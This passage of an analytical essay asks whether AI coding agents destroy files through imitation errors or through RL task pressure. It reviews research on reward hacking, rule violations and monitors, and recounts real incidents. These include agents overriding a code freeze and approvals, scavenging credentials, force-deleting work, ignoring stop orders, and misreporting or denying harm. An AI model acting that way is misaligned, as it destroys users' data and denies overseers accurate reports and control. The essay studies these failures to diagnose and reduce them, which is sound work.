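This is some of the best available evidence for task pressure, because OpenAI could examine the training runs directly. An increase during RL can't be left over from pretraining. But OpenAI was investigating its own models, and the report includes no comparison with a model trained under a different reward. The behaviour was also mostly cheating and unauthorised access, so the evidence supports the general mechanism more than it explains why agents delete files.

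Chen and colleagues likewise attribute agents' over-persistence to training for completion, but they tested finished models and didn't compare them with versions that lacked this training.

### Indifference, and damage that pays

Task pressure can lead to damage in two ways. An agent may be indifferent to damage, meaning that damage doesn't change its score. Or it may choose to cause damage as a means to a higher score.

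An agent rewarded for completing tasks may destroy something without wanting to hurt anyone, either because it is indifferent to the damage or because the damage is a means to a higher score. One way to tell which is to ask whether the score would change if someone silently undid the damage right after the agent caused it. If the agent deletes a colleague's notes while emptying a build folder, restoring them would leave the score unchanged, so the agent was indifferent. Deleting a test that its code can't pass is a means, because restoring the test would lower the score. The same is true of deleting someone's archive to free disk space that the build needs.

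Suppose the agent at the blocked step could also move the old folder somewhere safe and then continue, with the same 90% chance of passing. Moving and deleting would get the same score, so RL would favour neither. The agent would probably keep whichever habit it already had from imitation, and even a small penalty for deletion would make RL favour moving the folder. But if moving the folder took a few extra steps and lowered the chance of passing to 89%, RL would start to favour deletion slightly.

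When damage helps an agent complete its task, the penalty for it has to be larger than the reward it earns. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that a model could complete within the rules, but in which certain ways of breaking a rule scored higher than anything the rules allowed. In one task, a four-billion-parameter model had to finish a set of jobs using its own computer and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit but nothing enforced it, and extra requests let the model finish more work and score higher.

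Before RL, in 12.5% of attempts, the model broke the limit and scored higher than any honest run could. After RL on the score alone, it did so in 70.8% of attempts. Every attempt, before and after RL, met the task's minimum goal, so the model broke the limit to get a better score, not because it was stuck.

Shen also tested a training mix in which only a quarter of the tasks rewarded violations. The violation rate on tasks of that kind still reached 97.9% after 128 updates, so a developer who accidentally includes some badly scored tasks can't rely on the well-scored ones to cancel them out. But the experiment used a small model and tasks that Shen designed to reward violations, and it didn't measure how often ordinary coding tasks reward destruction.

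### How a rare action becomes common

RL can strengthen an action only if the model sometimes takes it, and a model can learn destructive actions by imitating people. Programmers often advise each other to delete a folder and start over, so a base model will probably do this occasionally when something is stuck. If doing so earns reward, RL can make it routine.

The formula makes the average push roughly proportional to p when p is small, so a rare action becomes more likely only slowly at first. In the simplest model of training, each update adjusts only the odds of clearing the folder rather than asking. In this model, an action that starts at 0.1% stays below 1% for about nine-tenths of the updates it needs to reach 50%, then rises quickly. An action that starts out ten times rarer takes about ten times as long. Real training methods rescale the scores and learn from small samples, so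 the timing will differ, but a developer who checks early could easily see nothing wrong.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harmless behaviour in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used RL to train models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding them only when the whole quotation appeared. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it.

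These results don't establish 0.5% as a general threshold, because the models were different sizes and a longer run might have succeeded. Commercial training is also much larger. If each of DeepSeek's three million daily sandboxes hosted one run, an action that occurred in one run in 10,000 would occur 300 times a day.

Other research supports the idea that RL often selects from patterns learned through imitation. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that RL amplified one of the patterns in a model's pretraining data while the others collapsed. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that some patterns became much more common because RL matched each type of problem with the strategy that worked best on it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that base models often catch up with their RL-trained versions if they get enough attempts, which suggests that the base models already had many of the successful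 strategies.

Researchers disagree about whether RL can do more than strengthen behaviour a model already has. Clay and colleagues found that RL can produce behaviour that was almost absent from the base model if the reward gives partial credit along the way. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a base model widened the range of problems it could solve, while RL after fine-tuning mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

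Shen reports new violations on some tasks where the original model had shown none. For the task with limited requests, though, the original model was tested in 36 attempts at nine cases. A model that broke the limit 5% of the time would have about a 16% chance of showing no violations in 36 attempts, so the original model may also have committed some of the violations reported as new, but too rarely for the test to catch them.

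When RL amplifies a rare action such as deleting a folder, the model first learned the action through imitation, but it would have stayed rare without RL. The policy gradient reinforces the action in the same way whether it began as an accurate copy of what programmers do or as an imitation error. If an agent clears folders in half of its blocked steps after RL, it would be misleading to say that the behaviour came from human text just because a base model occasionally does the same thing.

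### Can't developers reward caution instead?

The main objection to the task-pressure explanation is that nothing in RL inherently favours recklessness. The same update that makes an agent more likely to delete something can make it more likely to ask a question first, if asking earns reward. On this view, RL can correct destructive behaviour as well as cause it.

The evidence for this is good. Trinh and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for asking relevant questions and covering all of the gaps in the task. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and databases. When Shen subtracted 1 from the score of any run that broke a rule, profitable violations on the task with limited requests fell to zero in 48 attempts, and the model still did slightly more work than it had before RL.

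But somebody has to anticipate the case and score it. OpenAI, for example, added the simulated user to GPT-5.3-Codex's training only after noticing the problem with users' edits. Until someone changes the reward, an ordinary test-based score will continue to reinforce task completion.

The score also needs careful design. Li and Shi found that a penalty with no reward for finishing produced models that solved nothing, since an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. RL also can't strengthen cautious behaviour unless the model sometimes tries it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes small text-based games in which models settled on strategies with good visible scores before they tried the safe one. Li and Shi dealt with this by adding a few scripted examples of good behaviour early in training.

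Developers may not have to anticipate every case, because caution can generalise. Shen took models trained on tasks with limited resources and tested them on unfamiliar tasks whose rules changed partway through. The model trained with the penalty finished without breaking a rule in 89.1% of attempts, versus 53.1% for the model trained on the score alone. The transfer was weaker in another test, where training with a penalty on software repair reduced profitable violations on a resource task only from 45.2% to 27.4%.

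A more general approach is to penalise anything that can't be undone. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that earlier RL research penalised agents for making states unreachable, and that agents can learn to recognise irreversible actions from the order in which events normally happen. Such a penalty would cover many deletions nobody had anticipated. However, users often want things permanently deleted, and an agent with a strong enough penalty would refuse to clean a folder when asked.

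The correct score for a deletion depends on whether the user wanted it. An ordinary training sandbox has no user and its files belong to nobody, so the designer has to decide which files matter and build that into the scoring.

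## What evidence would tell the two explanations apart?

Imitation error and task pressure can lead to the same deletion, so a single command is rarely enough to identify the cause. But the two explanations predict different patterns across many deletions.

| Question | If imitation error is the main cause | If task pressure is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Do the deletions help with the task? | Some do, but others are irrelevant or ruin it | They help, or at least don't get in the way |
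| Do they cluster at blocked steps? | About as much as developers' own deletions do | More than developers' do, because asking earns nothing |
| Does the agent mention a prohibition before breaking it? | Seldom, because it has missed or lost the rule | Often, with a reason to go ahead anyway |
| Does the rate fall as models become more able? | Yes, towards the developers' rate | Not unless the reward changes too |
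| Does the rate differ between a base model and the same model after RL? | It is already high in the base model | It rises during RL |
| Is the rate higher than that of developers with the same access? | Yes, but less so as imitation improves | Yes, mainly where stopping would lose reward |

### What the deletions look like

The most useful deletions to count are those that ruin the agent's own task. They lose the agent its reward in RL, so they should be much rarer if task pressure is the cause. A deletion that does nothing for the task, like the stray `~/` in Claude Code's cleanup command, is weaker evidence. It looks like an imitation error, but an agent under task pressure may also destroy things for no benefit if the tests don't check for the damage.

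Whether mistakes repeat is a separate question from whether they help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models many times on the same tasks and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error can be split into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Hägele and colleagues found that on coding tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when models took more actions. This doesn't clearly favour imitation error over task pressure, because task pressure involves a badly specified reward. They believe their tasks had no meaningful flaw in the reward, and they worry that bias would dominate where the reward is badly specified.

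A mistake that repeats isn't necessarily a sign of task pressure either, because an imitator's errors can be concentrated in a few contexts.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents as simulations to test whether models repeat harmful choices. They took 208 sessions that ended in various kinds of harm, returned each to its first harmful step, and had the same model choose again five times. Only 14 sessions counted as rare slips, where the model seldom made the harmful choice again. However, a mistake that a model makes in 90% of runs will appear among harmful sessions far more often than one it makes in 1%, so the sample over-represents mistakes that repeat.

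Wang and colleagues also changed one thing at a time before the harmful step. In 63 sessions, the harm at least halved when they removed the task's request for that step or the pressure to take it. In 53, it at least halved when they added a warning about the hazard. Those 53 may need neither explanation, since a developer who didn't know about the hazard might have done the same.

If task pressure causes deletions, they should cluster at steps where the agent is blocked and asking for help earns no more reward than failing. To test this, researchers need to compare the deletion rate at blocked steps with the rate at ordinary steps, not just count the deletions that followed an obstacle. They also need the same rates for people, because people can act rashly when stuck, as GitLab's engineer did, and an agent could be imitating them. Clustering favours task pressure only if it is stronger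 in agents than in people.

Making the user's request more urgent doesn't tell the two explanations apart, because that pressure comes from the prompt, while task pressure comes from training. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a rule against air travel. When the request was urgent, the agent ruled out every train and then decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgency, it also found no permitted option, but it refused. The agent could have learned to respond to urgency this way from people who cut corners to meet deadlines.

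Many agents write out some reasoning before they act. If an agent has lost track of a rule, its reasoning shouldn't mention the rule, while an agent under task pressure might mention it and give a reason to break it. The findings so far are mixed. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions, and it found none in which the agent named the hazard before acting, although a tool had already shown the agent the hazard in 64 of the sessions. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found an explicit rationale in 72% of the episodes in which agents exploited weaknesses in how a task was set up or graded. Such exploits usually take a plan, so they are more likely than careless deletions to appear in the reasoning.

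Jiang and Tang report that weaker models tended to forget rules, while more capable ones acknowledged them and argued for an exception. Such arguments could still come from imitation, since human text has many examples of people talking themselves into breaking a rule. An agent that is merely indifferent to damage may also write nothing about it.

### Comparing models with each other and with people

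If deletions come from imitation error, better imitation should bring an agent's deletion rate down towards the developers' rate. More ability won't reduce task pressure by itself, and could lead to more deletions if the agent gets better at finding drastic workarounds.

Wang and colleagues found 23 simulated incidents in which older or weaker models caused harm and five current models did not, which fits the imitation-error explanation. But *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which puts agents under pressure to meet performance targets, reports that violations fell in five of nine newer models and rose in four. Only two of these changes, both increases, were clearly larger than chance would produce. Developers also change the pretraining data, the rewards and the safety training between versions, so neither result isolates the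 effect of ability. A fairer test would compare different sizes of one model after the same reinforcement learning.

Testing one model before and after RL comes closest to isolating the effect of RL. But base models rarely work through a task, so they may seldom get into a position to delete anything. In an invented example, a base model reaches a blocked step in 5% of tasks and deletes something in 20% of those cases. After RL, it reaches a blocked step in 60% of tasks and deletes something in 10% of those. RL has halved the deletion rate at blocked steps, but deletions have risen from 1% of tasks to 6%, which could be mistaken for strong evidence of task pressure.

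*Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) compares versions of a model from the same point in a task. One saved version works on the task up to that point. The researchers then copy the whole situation, including the history and the number of steps left, and have two versions continue from identical copies. In their simulated household, the version trained with RL got within two actions of success about six times as often as the version that had only supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the two on whole tasks would have mixed up how they got there with what they did next. Liu and Qian measured success, but the same method would work for deletions.

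The result will also depend on the reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models rarely cheated on coding tasks before RL, then learned to cheat when RL rewarded it. This shows that RL can teach models to cheat, but it is evidence about ordinary training only if ordinary rewards are similar. Thaman compared two released models with the same pretraining and found exploits in 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3's runs and 13.9% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. Thaman notes that all of the models' later training differs, not just the RL.

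If agents delete things as often as developers do, that would suggest the agents are simply copying human mistakes. A higher rate among agents wouldn't favour either explanation, because both predict it. For a fair comparison, the developers should work on a stranger's machine with the same instructions and permissions as the agents, because on their own machines they already know which folders matter.

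### When the demonstrator is another agent

Researchers could avoid the weakness of base models by fine-tuning them on transcripts of agents at work. But if those agents were trained with RL, the fine-tuned model may copy destructive behavior that task pressure produced in them. It could then have a high deletion rate before any RL of its own, which a researcher could easily mistake for imitation error even though the model may have imitated the agents accurately.

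Removing the deletions from the transcripts may not help. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) fine-tuned a model to prefer deletion, had it produce transcripts for safe tasks, and threw out every transcript that mentioned anything destructive. A second model trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The first model acquired its preference through fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't show that habits learned in RL spread the same way.

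Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, found something similar with invented transcripts that resemble RL runs. After training on these transcripts with every harmful step removed, a model leaked confidential information in 24.6% of tests, up from 4.6%. Transcripts that were harmless from the start also raised the rate, to 15.5%, so some of the increase came from the fine-tuning itself. Dixit makes no claim about real RL.

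Even pretraining is no longer a clean baseline, because the data now includes agent transcripts that people post online and others that developers add. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an intermediate stage of training that used data in which the model corrected faulty turns from its own agent work and continued from there. That data was meant to reduce cheating, so agent transcripts can make a starting model either more or less careful.

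One option is to start with an older model. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) used two small models trained before RL on automatically checked tasks became standard, so that earlier RL wouldn't affect the results. But older and smaller models are also worse at the long tasks in which many deletions happen.

### Why an agent's confession doesn't settle it

An agent asked why it deleted something will usually give a plausible motive. It produces this answer the same way it produces any other text, by continuing the transcript, which contains the command and its result but not the internal computation that selected the command. The agent may therefore write that it rushed, or that it ignored a warning, because that is what a person in its position would write.

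An agent's explanation for a destructive action is weak evidence of the cause, because agents' accounts are unreliable even about what happened. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

Asking the model in a separate conversation has a similar problem, because it doesn't show whether the model recognised a violation while it was working. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, models judged between 61% and 96% of their own violations to be unethical, which shows only that they could recognise a violation when asked to look for one.

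Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence, since it can influence what the agent does next. But as Jiang and Tang note, this reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision. A stronger test is to remove the supposed reason, rerun the same step, and see whether the agent still deletes the files.

### How much one case can show

Suppose we think task pressure and imitation error are equally likely to be the main cause of deletions. Suppose also that 60% of deletions clear an obstacle if the main cause is task pressure, and 30% do if it is imitation error. (These figures are invented.) We then pick a deletion at random and find that it cleared an obstacle. This is twice as likely if task pressure is the main cause, so the odds in favor of task pressure go from 1:1 to 2:1, and its probability rises from one half to two thirds.

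Now suppose we only see deletions that somebody wrote about, and people are ten times as likely to write about one that cleared an obstacle, because it makes a better story. About 94% of published deletions would then clear an obstacle if task pressure were the cause, and 81% if imitation error were. Finding one more published deletion that cleared an obstacle would raise the probability of task pressure from 50% to only 54%. If people published only deletions that cleared an obstacle, the probability would stay at 50%.

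Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their catalogue probably overrepresents the kinds of incidents people write about. Reports can also get basic facts wrong. In one headline, an AI agent was blamed for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

Additional features add less evidence when they overlap. An agent that deletes a folder to get past an obstacle has both helped its task and acted at a blocked step, so counting these as two independent pieces of evidence would exaggerate the case for task pressure. Counting ten similar reports about one model as ten independent pieces of evidence would be the same mistake.

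### What "both" has to mean

Almost any collection of deletions fits the claim that both explanations are true, so the claim is informative only when it includes how much each training stage contributes.

Suppose developers delete something valuable at 1% of blocked steps and an imperfect imitator does so at 3%. Rewarding finished tasks then multiplies the odds of deletion by four. These numbers are invented too:

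| | Without RL on tasks | With RL on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 1% | 3.9% |
| Imperfect imitator | 3% | 11% |

The finished agent's rate is 10 percentage points above the developers' rate. Without the RL, 8 of those points would disappear. With perfect imitation, about 7 would. The two add up to more than 10 because about 5 of the points appear only when both problems are present:

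(11 − 3) − (3.9 − 1) = 5.1

In this example, fixing either problem would prevent most of the extra deletions, so we couldn't divide the blame into two percentages that add up to 100.

Measuring this would take at least four models from the same family, a weaker and a stronger imitator of developers, each with and without RL on tasks. Researchers would keep agent transcripts out of the training before RL and start every model from identical copies of the blocked steps, as in Liu and Qian's method. Developers would face the same steps, to measure how often humans take destructive actions. Two more models, trained with the same RL but with a reward that penalizes damage, would show whether any increase came from task pressure or from another effect of RL.

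## What do the recorded deletions show?

Public incidents show what an agent was doing when it destroyed something, whether anything was blocking its task, and what it had misunderstood. They can't isolate the effect of RL because they have no control group.

In some cases the agent makes a slip, meaning that it intends something harmless but the command does something else. In others it has a false belief, so the command works as intended but the agent is wrong about what it will delete. An agent can also override a limit, going ahead despite an instruction or boundary in its context. Slips are easiest to explain as imitation error, and overridden limits as task pressure. False beliefs fit either explanation, because imitation error and task pressure could each lead an agent not to check.

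### Limits the agent had in front of it

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The app stored records of executives and their companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission.

The agent later wrote that it had seen database queries return no results. It treated this as a fault and ran a command that changes a database's tables to match the app's code. The command wiped live records of about 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

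Because of the freeze, the agent appears to have overridden a limit. It later cited the instruction and wrote that it had panicked, but an agent's own account is weak evidence of its motive. It may also have believed that the database was empty and that deleting it would lose no data.

The obstacle is clearer in the PocketOS case from April 2026. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Jer Crane, who runs the company, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing changes. The agent encountered mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains,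 but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes.

The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database that customers depended on. In nine seconds, one request deleted the database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. PocketOS's newest separate backup was about three months old, though Railway later recovered the data.

Afterwards the agent cited rules against guessing and against running destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume isn't a Git command, so the agent violated the purpose of the second rule more than its wording. Its search for a token is better evidence that it overrode a limit. A developer without the right access would normally ask for it, but an agent trained on a test-based reward gets no credit for asking. Still, the false belief caused most of the harm, because Crane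 would have lost very little if the volume had really belonged to staging alone.

The incident involving three virtual machines at OpenAI is the strongest case for task pressure. The GPT-5.6 system card includes a short summary of it, written by the automated monitor that reviews OpenAI's internal traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, could not find the three approved names in one namespace, a part of the system with its own list of names. It chose three other machines instead, killed active processes on them, and force-removed worktrees, which are separate working copies of a Git project. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected. The summary does not mention any work being recovered.

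Git does not remove a worktree that contains uncommitted changes unless it is run with the force option. If Sol used Git's own command for the forced removal, it switched off the check meant to prevent this loss.

Sol's beliefs are less clear. It may have falsely concluded that the user had misremembered the names and meant the machines it could see. Or it may have known that these were different machines and decided they were acceptable substitutes. The word "substituted" in the summary suggests the second reading, but the monitor chose that word, and a transcript could support either. On both readings, the user had approved three particular machines and Sol went beyond that approval. When it reached a blocked step, it carried on, although a one-line question would have been enough.

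OpenAI gives another example, in which Sol destroyed nothing. A remote job couldn't read its cloud files, so Sol searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but hadn't authorised this. The PocketOS agent, which came from a different developer, responded to an access problem in much the same way, so the habit is probably not specific to OpenAI's training. Both companies use human text and RL, so the similarity doesn't show which stage of training produced the habit.

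### Wrong about what the command would delete

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free online courses about data. In March 2026, he published an account of using Claude Code to move another website onto the same Amazon cloud setup as the course site. Claude Code had advised keeping the two separate, but he wanted to save a little money. He managed the setup with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems and records everything it has created in a state file.

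Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and started creating duplicate resources. He stopped it and asked Claude Code to find and delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he gave the agent an archive from the old computer, and the agent restored the old state file, which listed the live course site.

Claude Code then proposed deleting everything through Terraform, because this would be cleaner than removing items one by one. The command `terraform destroy` removes whatever the state file lists. Here it removed the course platform, the database with two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account, and he had his database back about a day later.

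Nobody had forbidden the command, and Grigorev saw the proposal before the agent acted on it and thought it made sense. A competent developer with nearly the same information accepted the plan, so we don't need imitation error or task pressure to explain why an agent proposed it. The agent's one advantage was that it had just replaced the state file itself and could have read it.

GPT-5.6 Sol wiped Bruno Lemos's production database in July 2026. According to eWeek, a screenshot shows the agent writing that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", which cleared the tables. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and many of them empty the database first so that every run starts from the same state, which is harmless on a test database. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, an entry about a different user's loss, lists the Lemos case as happening during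 local testing, so Sol probably mistook the production database for a test copy.

The reports mention no obstacle, no instruction against running tests and no recovery. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that Sol ran the tests unprompted. If so, part of the behaviour could come from RL, because OpenAI has trained coding models to run tests repeatedly until they pass. But running the tests was harmful only because of the database they were connected to, and training in throwaway sandboxes gives an agent little reason to check which database the tests use.

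An instruction doesn't help when the agent doesn't know it is violating that instruction. The developer who lost 48,218 files through Windows junctions had told Claude Code to leave the originals alone. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* adds that the agent had eleven repair jobs and finished ten without trouble. The last was to rebuild a test environment, and nothing was blocking that job. The cleanup deleted 55,550 files in under two minutes, though only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The agent immediately told the developer that it had broken something, but the project's Git history was gone, and the developer couldn't recover the files' contents from the surviving list of names.

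An agent that appears to ignore an instruction has sometimes lost it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, gave OpenClaw, an AI assistant, access to her main email account after it had worked well on a test account. 24tv.ua reports that it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued when she told it to stop. According to Yue, the larger inbox had filled the agent's context, and her instruction to ask first was lost when the software condensed the conversation.

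### Commands that hit the wrong folder

On 10 July 2026, the day after GPT-5.6 came out, the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all of the files on his Mac. He was using Codex for a cleanup task in a high-autonomy mode called Ultra, and had given it full access to the computer. According to the AI Incident Database, a sub-agent (a second copy of the model that handles part of the job) got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf` on his whole user folder. Shumer stopped it partway through. The reports describe no obstacle to the cleanup and no rule against the deletion.

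By Sottiaux's account, deletions like this began with an attempt to redirect `$HOME`. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, makes it easy to get this wrong. Consider this line:

`HOME=/tmp/work rm -rf "$HOME"`

The command appears to delete `/tmp/work`, but the shell fills in `$HOME` on the right before the new setting on the left takes effect, so it deletes the user's real home folder. Something similar can happen when an agent changes `$HOME` in one command and cleans up in another. If each command starts in a new shell, the change is lost before the deletion runs. OpenAI didn't specify in its public statement which version occurred, so these are only possible explanations.

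Developers redirect `$HOME` when they want to keep a test away from their personal settings, so the model could have learned to do this from human scripts. A careful script usually stores the temporary folder's path in a separate variable and uses that variable to delete the folder. An agent that copies the redirection but gets the deletion wrong has made a clear imitation error. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how often human scripts and the model delete `$HOME` after redirecting it.

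In Joey Kudish's case, by contrast, nothing was blocking the agent. Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. eWeek reports that Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which began deleting files from Kudish's home directory. He recovered his files from backups.

A slip explains the wrong path but not the decision to clean up. A test-based reward doesn't easily explain that decision either, because the work was already done and tidying up would rarely change the score. The agent might have learned the habit from developers who tidy up after themselves, or from a grader that scores neatness as well as correctness.

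Another Codex user posted the command that went wrong in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. The user had asked the agent to move a project folder, and the agent tried to delete one folder whose path contained spaces. It put one pair of quotation marks inside another, which can make Windows read a path as several separate pieces. Other projects in the parent folder disappeared, though the user restored them from a backup. The same command then checked whether the intended folder was gone and printed "deleted" if it was, but it did not check whether anything else had been deleted.

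A similar case occurred in August 2026, when a deletion safeguard wiped developer Sebastien Guillemot's home directory. He had asked Anthropic's Claude Fable to write a script to clear out the temporary files that agents leave behind. Tom's Hardware reports that Fable started a safety review without being asked. Anthropic's software flagged the script as risky and switched to weaker models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8, which ran the test with the reused variable name. Guillemot recovered most of the 700 GB from Git, session logs and other sources.

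The article suggests that Fable might have caught the bug. If stronger models make fewer mistakes like this, the cause is a lack of skill and the problem should shrink as models improve. But one bug after one downgrade can't establish that stronger models make fewer of these mistakes.

### "Honest mistake" or "overeagerness"?

OpenAI has given two accounts of Sol's behaviour. Sottiaux called the home-directory deletions an honest mistake, which sounds like imitation error. The explanation in the system card sounds more like task pressure. There, OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour in coding to a mix of "overeagerness to complete the task" and reading instructions as allowing anything they don't clearly prohibit.

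The accounts mostly describe different acts. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, a day before Shumer lost his files, and based the relevant part on real and simulated internal use. Sottiaux was explaining a handful of later user reports. Picking three substitute machines is very different from deleting a folder because a variable had the wrong value, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* treats the card as documenting the same behaviour.

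The two accounts overlap on carelessness. OpenAI lists three forms of the problem: getting around restrictions, being careless with actions that may destroy things outside the task, and misreporting results. Deleting `$HOME` without checking where it points could easily count as careless. Kudish's case fits both accounts, since the agent overeagerly started a cleanup that nobody wanted and then got the path wrong.

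The way OpenAI collected its evidence may make the two accounts look further apart than they are. Its monitor looks for misalignment in the reasoning the model writes before acting. A decision to use other machines is likely to appear there, so the monitor should catch it more reliably than a mistyped variable, which may follow a sensible written plan to delete a temporary folder. Users report any failure that loses their files. Both kinds of failure could be present in both settings, with each method mainly detecting one.

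OpenAI also suspects that Sol's severe oversteps come partly from greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and says that prompts urging persistence can strengthen the effects. If Ultra mode pushes an agent to keep going, overeagerness might also have contributed to Shumer's loss, but persistence doesn't explain why the agent got the path wrong.

Neither account explains the deletion of the Lemos database very well. That deletion did not involve `$HOME`, and Sottiaux said only that his explanation applied to the most common case. The card's description of carelessness is closer, but it could describe almost any accidental deletion.

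### The August fixes

OpenAI promised a full post-mortem within days of Sottiaux's statement. The causes and fixes below come from two second-hand summaries, so the details are less certain than if they came directly from OpenAI.

According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, the agent had reused system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary cleanup commands. OpenAI responded by instructing Codex not to reuse those variables, strengthening automatic checks on high-risk deletions, and adding RL safety training against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays a report by The Decoder, says that deletion commands now verify their target first and that OpenAI removed one way full-access mode could turn on unintentionally.

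According to Sottiaux, the model wrote the faulty command, so a patch to Codex can block the command without changing the model's tendency to write it. Renascence describes the problem as a bug in which a cleanup routine ran in the wrong place, which makes the routine sound like part of Codex's code.

The new instruction also partly reverses OpenAI's earlier decision to rely on training instead of extra prompting. OpenAI had used such prompting to stop previous models from overwriting users' work, but it trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without the prompts, while also making them more autonomous. The system card shows that Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. The missing prompts plausibly contributed to the July deletions, but the test doesn't show that they caused them, because it covered users' edits and not home directories.

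Developers can use a reward to train away an imitation error as easily as a habit that an earlier reward created, so the RL fix doesn't show that RL caused the problem. The fix would be more informative if OpenAI had tested it separately from the new instruction and the target check. If all three changes arrived together and deletions then fell, nobody outside the company could tell which change reduced them.

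Reports have continued since August. Guillemot's loss and the case of the 48,218 files both involved Claude, so they don't test OpenAI's fixes. But a GitHub user, lasertiger, complained about Codex running a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. Systemd is the software that starts and manages services on most Linux machines. According to the title, the agent also ran random scripts, and the damage cost more than $10,000. The complaint is unverified, and without the commands, we can't tell whether the agent slipped, misunderstood the server, or met an obstacle while trying to reboot it.

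### Most of these agents were cleaning up

| Case | Cleaning up? | Obstacle | Relevant instruction or limit | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | Empty query results | Change nothing | Limit overridden, possibly with a false belief |
| PocketOS | No | Mismatched credentials | Don't guess | False belief and limit overridden |
| OpenAI's virtual machines | Yes | Names it couldn't find | Approval for three named machines | Limit overridden |
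| Grigorev | Yes | None at the deletion | None | False belief |
| Lemos | No | None reported | None reported | False belief |
| 48,218 files | Yes | None reported | Leave the originals alone | False belief |
| Shumer | Yes | None reported | None reported | Slip |
| Kudish | Yes | None | None reported | Slip in an unrequested cleanup |
| Codex on Windows | Yes | None reported | None reported | Slip |
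| Guillemot | Yes | None | Protect the home directory | Slip |

Seven of the ten agents were cleaning something up, and three had met an obstacle. If agents mainly destroyed things to get past blocked steps, we might expect most of them to have met an obstacle. In most of the ten cases, the plan already included deleting something, and the agent got the target wrong.

This counts somewhat against task pressure as the main cause, but agents run most of their deletion commands during cleanup, so most wrong deletions would happen there whichever explanation is correct. To take invented figures, if agents got seven of 1,000 deletions wrong during cleanup and three of 50 wrong at blocked steps, cleanup would account for 70% of the wrong deletions, even though a deletion at a blocked step would be more than eight times as likely to be wrong.

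The agents that overrode limits had all met obstacles, which is consistent with task pressure as the cause. But this pattern partly follows from how the categories are defined, because an agent has little reason to override a limit unless it blocks something the agent is trying to do.

A quick check would have prevented most of the false beliefs and slips. Claude Code could have read the state file before running `terraform destroy`, and Sol could have printed the value of `$HOME` or the address of the database. Either stage of training can leave an agent without the habit of checking, so the missing checks aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

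### Permissions and the size of the loss

Vaughan points out that every GPT-5.6 deletion reported in mid-July happened in full-access mode, without Codex's sandbox or approval prompts. *Directory Change Triggered Failure* says Lemos was using full access too. Under the default settings that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes, a mistaken command could still damage the current project, but it couldn't empty Shumer's home directory.

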